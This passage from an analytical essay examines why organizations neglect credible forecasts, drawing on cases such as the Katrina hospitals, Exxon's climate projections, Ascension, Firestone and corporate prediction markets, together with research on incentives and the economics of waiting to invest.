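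The hospital's owners called Katrina an "act of God" and said their emergency power met or exceeded the relevant codes. Those codes required only "careful consideration" of hazards such as floods, and a hospital could be accredited without raising its generators. *Dead in the Water*, an article in a Louisiana State University law journal, reports that 18 New Orleans hospitals were prone to flooding and that only two had both their generators and their switches above ground level. Accreditation inspectors visited Memorial two months before Katrina and listed dozens of deficiencies, none concerning its emergency plans.

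Hospitals had a reasonable case for spending the money on something else. Robert Wise, a vice president of the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, pointed out that moving an electrical system leaves less money for machines in intensive care. That is a serious objection to a $7.5 million project at a hospital with thin margins, but a weak one to a $10,000 pump. Hospitals could also have evacuated patients before the storm, as a lawyer for Memorial's patients argued, but moving very sick people is dangerous, hurricanes often change course, and the mayor's evacuation order exempted hospitals.

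Before Katrina, hospitals may also have expected to pay for only part of the harm, because Louisiana capped malpractice damages at $500,000. The state's Supreme Court ruled only after the storm that the LaCoste family's claim was for general negligence, which the cap didn't cover.

Even after the deaths in New Orleans, hospitals elsewhere didn't fix the problem. In 2012, more than seven years later, a New York University hospital evacuated its patients during a storm when its backup power failed. During the evacuation, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, wrote that backup systems are "a costly distraction from daily business, until they are needed". He later told ProPublica that major hospitals still had generators in basements likely to flood.

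### Ascension acted on its forecast

Ascension, a nonprofit chain with 139 hospitals, was so short of workers during the pandemic that it repeatedly took more than 500 beds out of use. In late 2021, it had 1,100 nursing vacancies in Michigan alone. *How a Sprawling Hospital Chain Ignited Its Own Staffing Crisis*, a New York Times investigation (Robbins, Thomas and Silver-Greenberg, 2022), traces the shortage partly to years of earlier cuts.

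The forecast they describe, however, was about money. Around 2013 Ascension's executives projected that costs would exceed revenue by $5.2 billion over the next five years, and they acted on it that same year by deciding to lay off thousands of workers. Michael Schatzlein, who ran more than a dozen of the hospitals, had to cut about 1,000 workers, or 3% of his staff.

Ascension earned $2.7 billion over those five years, $7.9 billion better than it had forecast. The staff cuts can explain only a little of the difference, since two executives told an industry conference in 2015 that "labor optimization" had saved nearly $500 million in three years. Ascension kept cutting staff anyway, laying off at least 500 workers in Michigan in 2018, when it made $2.2 billion. Three former executives said that managers whose hospitals missed their financial targets got no bonus, while a spokesman said that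 more of executives' pay depended on other goals, such as the quality of care.

Neither the Times reporters nor Ascension describes an internal forecast of how many nurses would be available, so there is no documented gap between what the chain expected about nurse supply and what it did. The clearest warnings came from nurses after the shortage had begun. In a formal complaint in July 2022, one wrote that "someone is going to die if this continues".

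In a statement to the Times, Ascension denied that its earlier decisions had caused the shortage, which it blamed on the pandemic and a national lack of nurses. It said its workforce had grown from the equivalent of 82,334 full-time employees in 2010 to 124,995 in 2020, and that the number of bedside nurses per discharged patient had risen by 64% since 2016. Some of the workforce growth came from acquiring hospitals. Academics told the Times that the nursing figure makes Ascension's staffing look better than it was because it leaves out outpatients, who take up a growing share of nurses' time.

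Ascension contradicts itself about staffing at its Genesys hospital in Michigan. In its statement, it first says Genesys had 5.82 employees per occupied bed in 2021, above the local benchmark. It later gives 5.67 for Genesys and 5.82 for the hospital's peers, which would put Genesys slightly below them.

### What Exxon's scientists projected

Exxon's forecasts are much better documented. In 1977 James Black, one of its scientists, briefed the company's Management Committee on the greenhouse effect, in which carbon dioxide from burning fuel traps heat in the atmosphere. In 1982 Exxon's research company prepared a confidential briefing that circulated widely among managers. It included a graph of expected warming that came from forecasting work in the Corporate Planning Department.

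Exxon also saw that the warming it predicted could reduce its own sales as well as harm the public. In a 1980 plan quoted in testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, the company wrote that the research mattered to Exxon because future public decisions "could impose limits on fossil fuel combustion".

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, measured the accuracy of the company's projections. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers for projections that gave both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels behind them. Seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five published papers from 1985 to 2003 qualified. These contained 16 projections, counting high, middle and low emissions scenarios separately. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic partners, and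 took the other four from outside research.

Supran and colleagues first compared the projected warming per decade with the warming that actually followed. This test penalizes a forecaster who understood the climate but guessed wrong about how much coal and oil people would burn. Their other test corrects for that by calculating how much warming each projection implied for a given amount of extra heating:

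*R* = 3.7 × (*W* ÷ *H*)

Here *W* is the warming in degrees Celsius and *H* is the extra heating in watts per square meter. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere adds about 3.7 watts per square meter, so *R* is the warming a doubling would bring over the same period. For example, if a model projected 1°C of warming from 2 watts per square meter of extra heating, *R* is 1.85°C. A projection passed either test if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed figures included zero.

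| Test | Passes, counting every scenario | Passes, counting each graph or table once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warming per decade | 10 of 16 (63%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Warming for a given amount of heating | 12 of 16 (75%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |

A vague projection can pass these tests easily, because wide error bars are hard to contradict. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error, *E*, with the error from assuming that temperatures would not change, *E*₀:

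Skill = 1 − (*E* ÷ *E*₀)

A perfect projection scores 100%, and a projection no better than assuming no warming scores zero. If the world warmed by 0.20°C per decade and a model had projected 0.14°C, its skill would be 70%. The 16 projections averaged 67% on both measures, and Exxon's own models averaged 72% and 75%. An earlier study of 18 academic and government projections found an average of 69%. Projections by James Hansen, the NASA scientist who warned Congress about global warming in 1988, scored between 38% and 66% on warming over time. Exxon's worst projection, from 1977, overestimated warming so much that it scored −49% when adjusted for emissions.

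Several of the 16 projections came from the same model or graph, so they are not 16 independent successes. The paper discloses that Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell fossil fuel shares. But they worked from documents in public archives, so anyone can check the scores.

Managers in 1982 couldn't know that the graph would turn out to be right, so the accuracy of the projections doesn't prove that executives believed them. The uncertainty that the scientists reported at the time is better evidence of what they told their bosses. The average uncertainty in their projections was ±21%, close to the ±16% of outside researchers, and the projections ruled out zero human-caused warming. Eleven documents from 1979 to 1985 also estimated when that warming would become distinguishable from natural temperature changes.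 The median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The UN's climate science panel announced in 1995 that it had detected a human effect.

### What Exxon said in public

Exxon was known as a pioneer of climate research for much of the 1980s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Exxon went from leader to skeptic on climate change research*. An internal memo from 1988 described a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect, and by 1990 Exxon was paying for a campaign that questioned the science. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections relied on "completely unproven climate models". In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said the models weren't good enough to show how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, although Exxon's 1982 projection had put the difference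 at 1.3°C of warming.

Exxon disputes its critics' account. In a press release, ExxonMobil (2015) said that it had done its research openly, that its scientists had produced more than 50 peer-reviewed publications, and that activists had "cherry-picked" employees' statements to suggest that the science was settled decades ago. When the 2023 study came out, a spokesman told the Associated Press that critics had misrepresented "well intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign (Borenstein and Bussewitz, 2023, *Exxon scientists knew almost exactly how bad climate change would be*). The company did not respond to the study's specific findings, according to the public broadcaster KQED.

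Exxon is right that it didn't hide the science from other scientists. Five of the 12 documents were published papers, and the projection with the highest skill score, 99%, appeared in a 1985 volume from the US Department of Energy. But those publications don't explain why Exxon's chief executives told the public that such models were useless. The executives may have sincerely doubted their own scientists, but the 1988 memo makes that harder to believe because it presents uncertainty as a message to promote.

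New York's attorney general accused Exxon of telling investors that it tested projects against one estimate of the future cost of carbon while using a much lower one internally. According to Inside Climate News' *Judge Clears Exxon in Investor Fraud Case Over Climate Risk Disclosure*, executives testified that the higher figure was for predicting demand for oil and gas and the lower one was for estimating direct costs. A judge dismissed the case in 2019 because the state had not proved that Exxon misled any reasonable investor. He said he was not absolving the company of responsibility for contributing to climate change, according to PBS's *Exxon Mobil wins lawsuit over climate change risks* (2019).

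The US Supreme Court heard arguments on October 5, 2026, in a lawsuit that Boulder, Colorado, brought against Exxon and the oil company Suncor. Boulder accuses them of knowingly contributing to climate change while concealing the dangers of their products. The ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026).

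### What oil companies paid to protect

Oil companies planned for warming when it threatened their own property. In 1996 engineers at Mobil, which merged with Exxon three years later, designed a gas project off Nova Scotia to allow for half a meter of sea-level rise. Exxon's Canadian affiliate, Imperial Oil, was a part owner. The next year Mobil ran newspaper advertisements arguing that climate science was "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action". *Big oil companies united to fight regulations* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) also reports that in 1989 Shell redesigned a $3 billion North Sea platform to stand a meter or two higher. Exxon's researchers and engineers were using climate projections to plan for the Arctic while its board called the projected effects of warming "very unclear", according to *What Exxon knew about the Earth’s melting Arctic* (Los Angeles Times, 2015).

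An Exxon spokesman replied that engineers routinely plan for both likely and unlikely risks. This is a good explanation of the engineering, because raising a platform by a meter costs little compared with losing it, and a company might do it even if it thought serious warming was improbable. Regulators also influenced some designs. Engineers on a partly Exxon-owned gas pipeline to Germany included protection against climate change partly to win approval from the authorities. The designs don't prove that executives expected serious warming, but they do show that companies thought the projections were good enough to justify spending on their own assets. The same companies were telling governments that the science was too uncertain to justify limits on emissions.

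Exxon's continued investment in oil is harder to judge. *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell* (Li, Trencher and Asuka, 2022) found a mismatch between the four companies' words and their spending from 2009 to 2020. But a forecast of warming didn't by itself make oil a bad investment. Exxon would lose sales only if governments restricted fossil fuels or customers abandoned them, as the company recognized in its 1980 plan.

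Resisting those restrictions was one way to act on the forecast, and it was cheap by the industry's standards. The Global Climate Coalition, a lobbying group whose members included Exxon, Mobil and Shell, had annual revenue of about $1.5 million at its peak. Exxon's foundation gave more than $15 million between 1998 and 2005 to organizations that questioned climate science. Because a forecast-action gap depends on the costs an organization itself faces, Exxon's spending isn't clearly an example of one. The company may have understood its interests well and pursued them in ways that harmed other people.

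The same forecast mattered to investors. Five Exxon studies between 1982 and 2005 implied that, to limit warming to about 2°C, the world could emit only 251 to 716 billion metric tons of carbon between 2015 and 2100. If governments had enforced such a limit, companies might have had to leave some of their oil and gas in the ground. Supran and colleagues found no sign that Exxon had told its investors about this.

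### Who bears the harm, and who hears the forecast?

Tenet's patients were in its building, and they or their families could sue. That gave the company a financial reason to protect them, though the patients had a stronger reason to want protection. The people harmed by climate change are spread across the world and across generations, and two decades after Katrina, Boulder is still arguing over whether its climate case may proceed. An AI developer's executives and shareholders would presumably be among the victims of a global AI catastrophe, but nearly all of the harm would fall on others.

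Patients at Memorial and Methodist never saw the hospitals' warnings, so they could not respond by choosing another hospital. The hospitals' assessments became widely known only through lawsuits. Exxon published some of its projections where few people outside the field would read them, then cast doubt on such projections to a much larger audience. AI developers, by contrast, publish warnings about their own technology, which gives customers, investors and governments a chance to respond.

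Publishing a forecast doesn't commit a company to acting on it. In September 2026, Exxon warned in its energy outlook that the world risked falling behind in cutting carbon emissions by 2050 (Dang, 2026, *Exxon Raises 2050 Global Emissions Forecast, Sees Slower Coal Decline*). Exxon now publishes a forecast of this kind every year, and it remains one of the world's largest oil companies.

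## How common is the gap, and what inside a firm produces it?

Kodak, Nokia, Memorial Medical Center and Exxon can't show how often organizations neglect their forecasts, because people wrote about them only after something had gone badly wrong. Suppose 1,000 firms each receive a credible forecast of a serious threat, and 200 of them do too little. If half of those 200 later get into trouble, along with 10% of the 800 that acted, 180 firms will be in trouble, and 100 of them (56%) will have neglected their forecasts. Anyone who studied only those 180 would think most firms neglect their forecasts, even though 80% of the original 1,000 acted.

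Hindsight also makes it easy to find a correct forecast. If 20 analysts at a company each independently have a 10% chance of describing what later happens, there is an 88% chance that at least one gets it right. A historian or lawyer who searches the files will probably find the correct forecast and has little reason to quote the wrong ones. Lawsuits skew the evidence further. If a New Orleans hospital had moved its generators in time, no lawsuit would have made its forecast public.

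Nobody seems to have published a study that could measure how common the gap is for serious threats. Such a study would need a random sample of forecasts that firms' leaders had accepted, chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out, and a record of what the firms then spent. There is much better evidence on how firms respond to routine forecasts of their own profits.

### Do firms invest in line with what they expect?

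Every quarter, a Duke University survey asks the chief financial officers of US companies how much they expect earnings and capital spending to change over the next 12 months. Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer (2016), in *Expectations and Investment*, compared the answers with what the companies went on to spend. Their basic equation was:

*Planned growth in investment* = *a* + *b* × *expected growth in earnings* + other factors

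In 56 quarters of national averages, each extra percentage point of earnings growth that finance chiefs expected went with about 0.6 points more planned investment growth. Among individual companies (1,133 observations from 2005 to 2012), the figure was about 0.4. Both figures would be close to zero if companies ignored their finance chiefs' expectations. Expectations also predicted actual investment, with an effect of about 0.6 points in both the national and the company data.

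A firm that expects 10% more profit has no particular reason to invest exactly 10% more, so a figure of 0.6 doesn't mean that companies ignored 40% of the forecast. It is more telling that expected earnings and a simple time trend explained about 62% of the variation in planned investment across the country. The link between expected earnings and planned investment held when Gennaioli and colleagues accounted for share prices, borrowing costs, cash flow and economic uncertainty.

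Causation could run the other way, if firms expect higher profits because they plan to build factories. But a year's investment adds little to what a company already owns, so it is unlikely to raise profits enough within 12 months to explain the result.

Large companies, then, mostly act on their forecasts about routine matters. The study provides much less evidence about how they respond to threats to their survival, because its questions covered only the next 12 months and it excluded firms that had lost money in the previous year. Its company-level data also came from finance chiefs who had chosen to identify their firms, which were larger and more profitable than average.

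Past profits also predicted the errors in the finance chiefs' forecasts, which suggests that the chiefs were projecting recent results too far ahead. A newer paper, *Long Term Expectations and Aggregate Fluctuations* by Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, finds a similar pattern over longer periods. When stock analysts are unusually optimistic about long-term profits, investment rises sharply, and earnings then disappoint one to two years later. In those episodes, firms would have done better to act less on the prevailing forecast.

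### People with no boss also respond weakly

Private investors have no board to persuade and no factories to close, so their portfolios show how closely people follow their own forecasts outside an organization. In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021) surveyed wealthy individual investors about the stock market returns they expected and matched the answers to their actual accounts. Investors who expected higher returns held more stock, but an extra percentage point of expected return went with only about 0.7 percentage points more of the portfolio in stocks.

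A standard formula in finance gives a sense of how small that is:

*Share in stocks* = (*expected return* − *safe return*) ÷ (*risk aversion* × *variance of returns*)

One extra percentage point of expected return should raise the share in stocks by 0.01 ÷ (4 × 0.04), or about 6 percentage points. Here 4 is the investor's risk aversion, a moderate value chosen for illustration, and 0.04 is the variance of returns, which corresponds to typical swings of 20% a year. The investors changed their share in stocks by about a ninth as much.

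The response was stronger among investors who were wealthier, paid more attention, traded more often or were more confident in their beliefs. Changes in belief predicted the direction of people's trades but not their timing. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from ordinary inattention and doubt. Careless survey answers could also account for some of it, because they make any link between beliefs and behavior look weaker than it is.

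Some apparent gaps come from goals other than returns. Mirova's *Four Facts About ESG Beliefs and Investor Portfolios* summarizes a later study by several of the same economists, with about 2,000 responses in each of ten survey waves. On average, investors expected funds chosen for environmental and social reasons to underperform the market by 1.4% a year. Someone who expects this and still buys such a fund may do so because they care about the environment.

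These figures describe individuals' savings, so they can't be applied to companies. But they are a reason not to assume that every slow corporate response has an organizational cause.

### Accurate forecasts that managers switched off

Some companies have run prediction markets, in which employees trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 when a project finishes on time trades at 60 cents, the price implies a chance of about 60%. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2013 draft; final version 2015), Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a maker of fuels, chemicals and other materials. They compared the markets' average squared error with that of the companies' experts, wherever an expert had forecast the same thing.

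| Company | Markets | Traders | Error compared with experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, 2005–2007 | 270 | 1,465 | 27% lower |
| Ford, 2010 | 149 | 902 | 26% lower |
| Koch Industries, 2008–2013 | 1,345 | 57 | 8–9% lower |

The comparison at Ford is the most demanding, because the company had long employed specialists to forecast weekly car sales and planned production around their forecasts. It is also the least certain, because it rests on 78 forecasts and a difference that large would turn up by chance about one time in ten. The results at Google and Koch were statistically much firmer, but the "expert" there was usually someone who had helped set the ranges for the contracts and may not have tried as hard as Ford's specialists.

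Managers sometimes used the results. Ford said it decided against a bike carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner partly because of trading in its market. At Google, traders correctly doubted that the company would meet its goal of hiring a certain senior executive, and it missed the goal for six quarters in a row. An executive then joked to the whole company, "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company", and described changes to the search. Google made the hire that quarter.

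But Cowgill and Zitzewitz also knew of four companies where senior managers had shut down or limited a market after it forecast trouble with a project. One of the projects, which the researchers couldn't name, became a well-known debacle. The managers may have been refusing to hear bad news, but they may also have already known about the problem and wanted to protect morale, or worried that employees would hold inside information about the company's shares. Google avoided markets on advertising revenue for that last reason. Four cases don't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many markets forecast trouble and stayed open.

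Most corporate prediction markets seem to have ended for more mundane reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that Google's first one wound down when its founders left and nobody knew what to do with it. Google started another in 2020. Michael Story, who worked on the Good Judgment Project (a large forecasting research program), writes in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* that few organizations have tried such systems and most of those have given them up. A company that drops a forecasting tool probably wasn't relying on it for important decisions, though it hasn't necessarily ignored a forecast.

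### Budgets that follow existing customers

Joseph Bower's *Managing the Resource Allocation Process* (1970) described how large companies decide what to fund. Engineers and salespeople propose projects, middle managers decide which to sponsor, and senior executives mostly approve what reaches them. A middle manager whose career depends on backing successful projects will choose ones with obvious buyers, and the most obvious buyers are the company's current customers.

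*Customer Power, Strategic Investment, and the Failure of Leading Firms* (Christensen and Bower, 1996) traces the consequences in the disk drive industry. Seagate was a leading maker of 5.25-inch drives, and by 1985 its engineers had working prototypes of a 3.5-inch drive. Marketing staff showed them to Seagate's main customers, desktop computer makers such as IBM, who wanted more storage and had little use for a smaller drive. The marketers therefore forecast weak sales, and Seagate shelved the project. Conner Peripherals, a new company whose founders included former Seagate employees, sold 3.5-inch drives to makers of portable computers, while Seagate didn't ship its own until 1988.

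Seagate's executives acted on the sales forecast they had, so this isn't a clear example of the gap between forecast and action. The mistake came earlier, when the company based its official forecast on the wrong customers' answers. Still, a Seagate engineer who believed in small drives could truthfully say that the company had known how to make them and had declined to.

Christensen built a general theory of "disruptive innovation" on cases like this, but the theory is less reliable than its fame suggests. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked industry experts about 77 examples from Christensen's books. Only seven fit all four main elements of the theory. This is another reason to be cautious about generalizing from chosen cases, though it doesn't refute the account of Seagate.

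### Paying for change without changing

Clark Gilbert's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005) separates two failures that are usually both called "inertia". Resource rigidity is failing to move money to a new business. Routine rigidity is failing to change how the organization works once the money has arrived.

Gilbert studied eight newspaper organizations as news moved online. At first they spent little on the internet, where there were few readers and little advertising. Once managers saw it as a threat to the printed paper, they spent more, but they also tightened central control and experimented less, and many of their websites largely reproduced the printed newspaper. Papers that set up a separate online unit did better, because the unit's staff could treat the web as a new business instead of a threat to the old one.

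This study covered eight organizations in one industry, and a later attempt to replicate it among book retailers and telecom companies had mixed results (König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl, 2021, *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*). According to *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a digest of the work from the business school ESCP, fear of loss led firms to free up money only when managers felt a medium amount of control over the outcome. The prospect of gain could also free up money, as long as managers felt in control. Creating a separate unit helped, as it had in the original study. So the distinction between funding and routines holds up fairly well, but the claim that a threat is what releases the money does not.

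Firestone, the American tire maker, is a good example of a company that invested in making a new product but kept its old factories. Donald Sull describes the case in *The Dynamics of Standing Still* (1999) and in a Harvard Business Review article of the same year, *Why Good Companies Go Bad*. In the 1960s Firestone saw radial tires displace the older "bias" design in Europe, where it had operations. Its own forecasts indicated that American carmakers and drivers would quickly switch too. Firestone responded by spending nearly $400 million on radial production, including a new plant.

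Radial tires lasted about twice as long as bias tires, so people driving the same distance would eventually buy half as many replacements. A forecast that radials would win was therefore also a forecast that the industry would need fewer factories. Firestone was still slow to close its bias plants. It also made radials by adapting its existing production methods, although radials needed much higher manufacturing quality, and in 1978 it had to recall millions of them. By 1979 its plants were running at 59% of capacity and it was renting warehouses for unsold tires. Its US tire business had used up more than $200 million in cash, yet the chief executive told the board there was no need to start closing plants. The Japanese tire maker Bridgestone bought the company in 1988.

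Sull thinks Firestone's managers found it hard to close plants because past success had left them strongly committed to their workers, their hometown of Akron, Ohio, and the Detroit carmakers. Closing a plant is expensive, and a company can reasonably delay if it expects a rival to close first, but those reasons don't easily justify paying to store unsold tires while insisting that demand would grow. Firestone is a clearer example of the forecast-action gap than Kodak because it acted on its forecast when that meant building but not when it meant closing plants.

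### Bad news that stays below

A forecast can also fail to reach anyone who could act on it, as happened when Nokia's middle managers were afraid to report delays. Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) shows that this can happen without fear. A manager who can't observe the truth directly may judge subordinates by whether their reports match the manager's own impression. The subordinates then do best by guessing that impression and reporting something close to it, so the manager learns less than the staff know, even though everyone behaves sensibly.

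Employee silence seems to be common. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. The sample is small, and one such occasion in a whole career was enough to be counted in the 85%.

Google's prediction markets help separate dishonest optimism from sincere optimism. Traders were far too optimistic about whether projects would finish on schedule. The estimates in Cowgill and Zitzewitz imply that when traders put the chance at 50%, it was really only about 25%. People working on a project, and their friends, were especially likely to bet on its success, as one would expect if they were trying to impress management.

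However, optimism at Google also rose and fell with the company's share price. A 2% rise in the shares one day added 3 to 4 percentage points to the price of good outcomes the next, and the effect soon vanished. Traders had no obvious strategic reason to exaggerate more on the day after the shares rose, so some of the optimism was probably sincere. New hires were more optimistic than others, and the bias had largely disappeared by the end of the period as traders gained experience. A project leader who promises an impossible date may believe it, and encouraging that leader to speak up will then not correct the forecast.

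### Attention that narrows under threat

Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton's *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981) reviewed research on individuals, groups and organizations and proposed that all three react to threats in a similar way. They take in less information, rely on what they already know and concentrate authority at the top. This can be useful when the threat is familiar, as a fire is to a trained crew, but it is harmful when the threat is new and the usual response is wrong.

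Gilbert's newspapers fit this pattern. Managing Research Library's *Organizational inertia* lists the contraction of authority and the loss of experimentation among Gilbert's propositions about perceived threats. It also explains how a company can become more alarmed about a forecast and less able to respond to it. For example, executives who hold daily crisis meetings about this quarter's sales may neglect a ten-year forecast they already have.

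Attention is difficult to measure, but chief executives' letters to shareholders are a reasonable proxy. *Cognition and Renewal* (Eggers and Kaplan, 2009) compared these letters at communications companies with when each company entered the new market for fiber optics. Companies entered sooner when their chief executives wrote more about the emerging technology, and later when they wrote more about existing technologies. But a chief executive who has already decided to enter a market may write about it, so the letters may partly reflect that decision rather than the attention that led to it.

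### Pay and careers shorter than the forecast

Sasson's colleagues at Kodak had little reason to worry about a threat that would arrive after they had left. Even an executive with only a 15% chance of leaving each year has a 44% chance of still being there in five years. If the annual bonus depends on profit, spending on protection now reduces the executive's pay this year, while most of the benefit goes to a successor.

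Many executives say they would make this kind of trade. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 financial executives. About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55% would delay a new project even if that somewhat reduced the company's value. These answers were hypothetical, but *Executive Incentives and the Horizon Problem* (Dechow and Sloan, 1991) found matching behavior. Chief executives in research-intensive industries tended to spend less on research in their final years in the job, and the effect was weaker among those who owned more of the company's shares.

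Boards that accept a ten-year forecast could change the bonus scheme to match, but they often don't, and the reason isn't obvious. *Inertia and Incentives* argues that economists can't explain this by themselves, because they study incentives apart from the surrounding culture and habits of thought, while organizational theorists usually study the culture and leave out the incentives. One plausible reason is that people also learn from a bonus scheme what their job is. Paying a film division to shrink would mean deciding that its managers' expertise no longer matters much, which is the same painful decision that acting on the forecast already required.

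### How to tell the causes apart

These causes look alike from outside, but they should leave different traces inside the company.

| Cause | What to look for |
| --- | --- |
| Budgets follow existing customers | Proposals that current customers want get funded, and equally promising ones for new customers don't, even when executives have plenty of cash |
| Routines don't change | The money moves, but the new unit uses the old methods, sales staff and measures of success, or the old plants stay open |
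| Bad news stays below | Anonymous forecasts by staff are much gloomier than the reports executives receive |
| Attention narrows | The forecast reaches executives in full, but their meetings cover fewer topics and fewer people make decisions as the threat grows |
| Pay and careers are too short | Spending on protection falls as executives approach retirement or a bonus deadline, and rises when they must hold shares for longer |

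These signs can help distinguish between explanations that otherwise seem equally plausible. At Firestone, top management received the forecast and the company allocated money, which suggests that the cause was routines and commitments rather than withheld news. At Memorial, an investigator would first check whether the memo about the switches ever left New Orleans. Nokia shows signs of several causes.

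The anonymous forecast is the easiest of these tests, and a company can run it before anything goes wrong. If staff privately expect what executives expect, and the company still isn't spending accordingly, better reporting won't help. The next step is to ask what the company would give up by spending the money, because some reasons for not acting would stop even a perfectly run firm.

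## When is it rational not to act on a forecast you believe?

A firm with honest reports and sensible bonuses may still decline to act on a forecast that everyone in it believes. It may want to protect its profits, wait for more information, or avoid risking bankruptcy by spending too early. The predicted harm may also fall mostly on other people, or be more than the firm can prevent alone. In any of these cases, the firm has no forecast-action gap, because its spending fits the costs it faces. The decision is good for the firm, but the firm is excused only if the decision would still look right after counting the harm to everyone else.

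### Profits the firm already earns

Kodak declined to sell Sasson's second digital camera because it would have reduced film sales. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) showed why a profit-maximizing monopolist might do this. Suppose an incumbent will earn $80 million from its old product, and a new product that replaces it would earn $100 million. The incumbent gains only $20 million from the switch because it gives up the $80 million. An entrant with no old product gains $100 million. If the new product costs $50 million to develop, the entrant should develop it and the incumbent shouldn't, even if they agree on every forecast.

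Arrow worked this out for inventions that cut production costs. If *P* is the monopolist's profit before the invention and *P′* its profit after it, the monopolist gains *P′* − *P*. An outsider who licenses a large enough improvement to a competitive industry can collect all of *P′*. The difference between their gains is never more than *P*, so it matters less for very valuable inventions. The incumbent in the example would gain $920 million from a product worth $1 billion, almost as much as an entrant would.

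Arrow assumed that nobody else could invent anything in the monopolist's market. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in a 1982 model, which *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) reviews alongside competing models. An incumbent and an entrant compete for a patent, and whoever spends more on research is certain to get it. Suppose the incumbent would earn $100 million if it won. If the entrant won, the entrant would earn $50 million and the incumbent would earn $30 million from the old product. The incumbent would therefore spend up to $70 million to win, while the entrant would spend at most $50 million. When the entrant is certain to enter unless the incumbent gets the patent first, the incumbent has more reason to invest than the entrant does, because two competing firms usually earn less between them than one monopolist.

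Research is rarely that predictable. Gilbert also reviews models by Jennifer Reinganum in which spending more only improves a firm's chances. The incumbent's incentive then depends on how likely it thinks a rival is to succeed. Suppose the new product would make the old one worthless, and launching it first would keep the rival out. If *p* is the chance that a rival launches it when the incumbent doesn't, then in millions of dollars:

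*Incumbent's gain from launching* = 100 − 80 × (1 − *p*)

The gain is $20 million if no rival is coming and $100 million if one is. Development costs $50 million, so the incumbent should go ahead once it puts the chance of a rival above 37.5%.

This makes the replacement effect a poor excuse for most companies that have forecast their own decline, because a forecast that a new technology will destroy the old business usually means that somebody else will sell the technology. Shapiro (2012) points out in *Competition and Innovation* that a firm generally has little incentive to innovate if it would keep its sales anyway. Kodak could reason that way in 1978, but this became much harder after Sony's demonstration in 1981. Shih defends Kodak better by arguing that digital cameras weren't a good business for it to enter. If the new product in the example would earn only $10 million, developing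 it for $50 million would be a mistake whatever happened to the old one.

An incumbent can also let others invent. According to Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, the conclusion that an incumbent will outspend an entrant assumes that the winner cannot sell the patent. If the winner can sell it, the firm that is better at research wins the race. So an incumbent that spends nothing on its own laboratory but saves enough cash to buy the winner may be acting on its forecast, although an outsider who saw only its research budget would think otherwise.

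The replacement effect explains some delays but does not excuse them. Shareholders may have no complaint about a delay that protects old profits, but customers wait longer for something better or cheaper. Arrow showed that even an outside inventor's reward never exceeds the benefit to society, and that a monopolist's reward is smaller still.

### News worth waiting for

Waiting has value when a firm can't reverse an investment and will soon learn more about whether it will pay. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

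If the firm builds now, it sells one widget at once and expects to earn an average of $100 a year after that. Together these are worth $1,100 today, or $300 after subtracting the factory's $800 cost. If the firm waits a year, it builds only if the price rises, in which case the factory is worth $1,650 and the profit is $850. A 50% chance of that profit a year from now is worth $386 today. Building now is profitable, but waiting is worth $86 more because the firm avoids owning a factory if the price falls to $50.

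The result holds even when the firm is fairly sure of the good outcome:

| Chance that the price rises | Value of building now | Value of waiting a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | $300 | $386 |
| 80% | $600 | $618 |
| 95% | $750 | $734 |

At 80%, the managers expect the price to rise and know that building now would make money, but they should still wait. They should build immediately only if the chance is above 88%. An outsider who read their forecast and saw the empty site could easily conclude that they didn't believe it.

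Most investments face a steady flow of news instead of one announcement. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied projects whose value changes continuously, and found that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. Pindyck derives the rule as follows, here in a simplified form that applies when the income a firm loses by waiting a year, as a share of the project's value, equals the interest rate:

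*Value at which to invest* = *cost* × *β* ÷ (*β* − 1), where *β* = ½ + √(¼ + 2*r* ÷ *σ*²)

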